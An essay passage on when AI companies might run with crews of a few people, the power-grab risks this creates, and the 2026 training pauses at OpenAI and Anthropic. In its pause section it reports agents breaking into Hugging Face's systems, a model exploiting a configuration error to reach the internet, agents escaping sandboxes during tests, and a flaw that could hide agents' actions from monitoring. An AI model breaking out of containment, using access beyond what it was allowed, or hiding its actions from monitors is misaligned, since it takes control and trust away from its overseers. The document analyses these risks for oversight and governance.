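
### When a company would actually have so few people

A small crew could become possible years before any company has one. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities. AI companies face little regulation, are keen on new technology and are already automating as much of their own research as they can.

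That is a reasonable guess for coding, where companies adopted agents within months. It is less convincing for weight storage and security administration, where serious failures are too rare to show quickly whether an agent is safe to leave alone. A growing company may also find new work for engineers whose previous work agents have taken over. But a company could also make the mistake of cutting its staff before the agents were ready, as Twitter cut its staff without having agents to replace them.

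Between those two dates, a leader planning a power grab could technically manage with a handful of people, but thousands of others would still be at work. The leader would have to lock them out or find an excuse to send them away, and they would notice. The leader would also have to guess which few people to keep, and could be as wrong as Musk was about Twitter's Sacramento data centre. A leader would have neither problem at a company that had already run normally for months with a crew of six.

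A company could find out when a small crew becomes able to run its stack by holding a drill in which six chosen people operate it for two weeks while everyone else stands by. The drill would give the board valuable information about the company's exposure, but it would give the same information to any executive tempted to exploit that exposure.

### The pauses of 2026

Trust can also go backwards. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their agents after incidents in which agents had acted without permission.

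In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then stopped some of its training. It held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Inference means running a model that has already been trained, so the pause also covered agents at work inside the company. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

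After the 11-day September pause, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and restarted training with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

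Anthropic's restrictions were narrower. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It is less clear whether the evaluations have resumed. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since published a second essay on slowing frontier AI development. But OpenAI had released another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December. So far the pauses have delayed the developers by weeks, which makes little difference to forecasts that disagree by years. A long industry-wide pause would matter much more, and the AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume there won't be one.

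Even a short pause is a problem for a company that depends on its agents. OpenAI could switch off its best models for 11 days because it still had engineers who could work without them. A company with a crew of six would be switching off the agents that do most of its work, possibly during an outage. To be able to pause, it would need either more people than its daily work required or an older model it trusted enough to leave running. Cutting agents off from the internet would also be harder once they were repairing services spread across several suppliers' clouds.

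Developers that take this seriously may keep more staff than they need. Insiders trying to seize power would not have that reason for restraint. They could ignore a pause and leave the agents running, accepting the risk that the agents would do something nobody had asked for.
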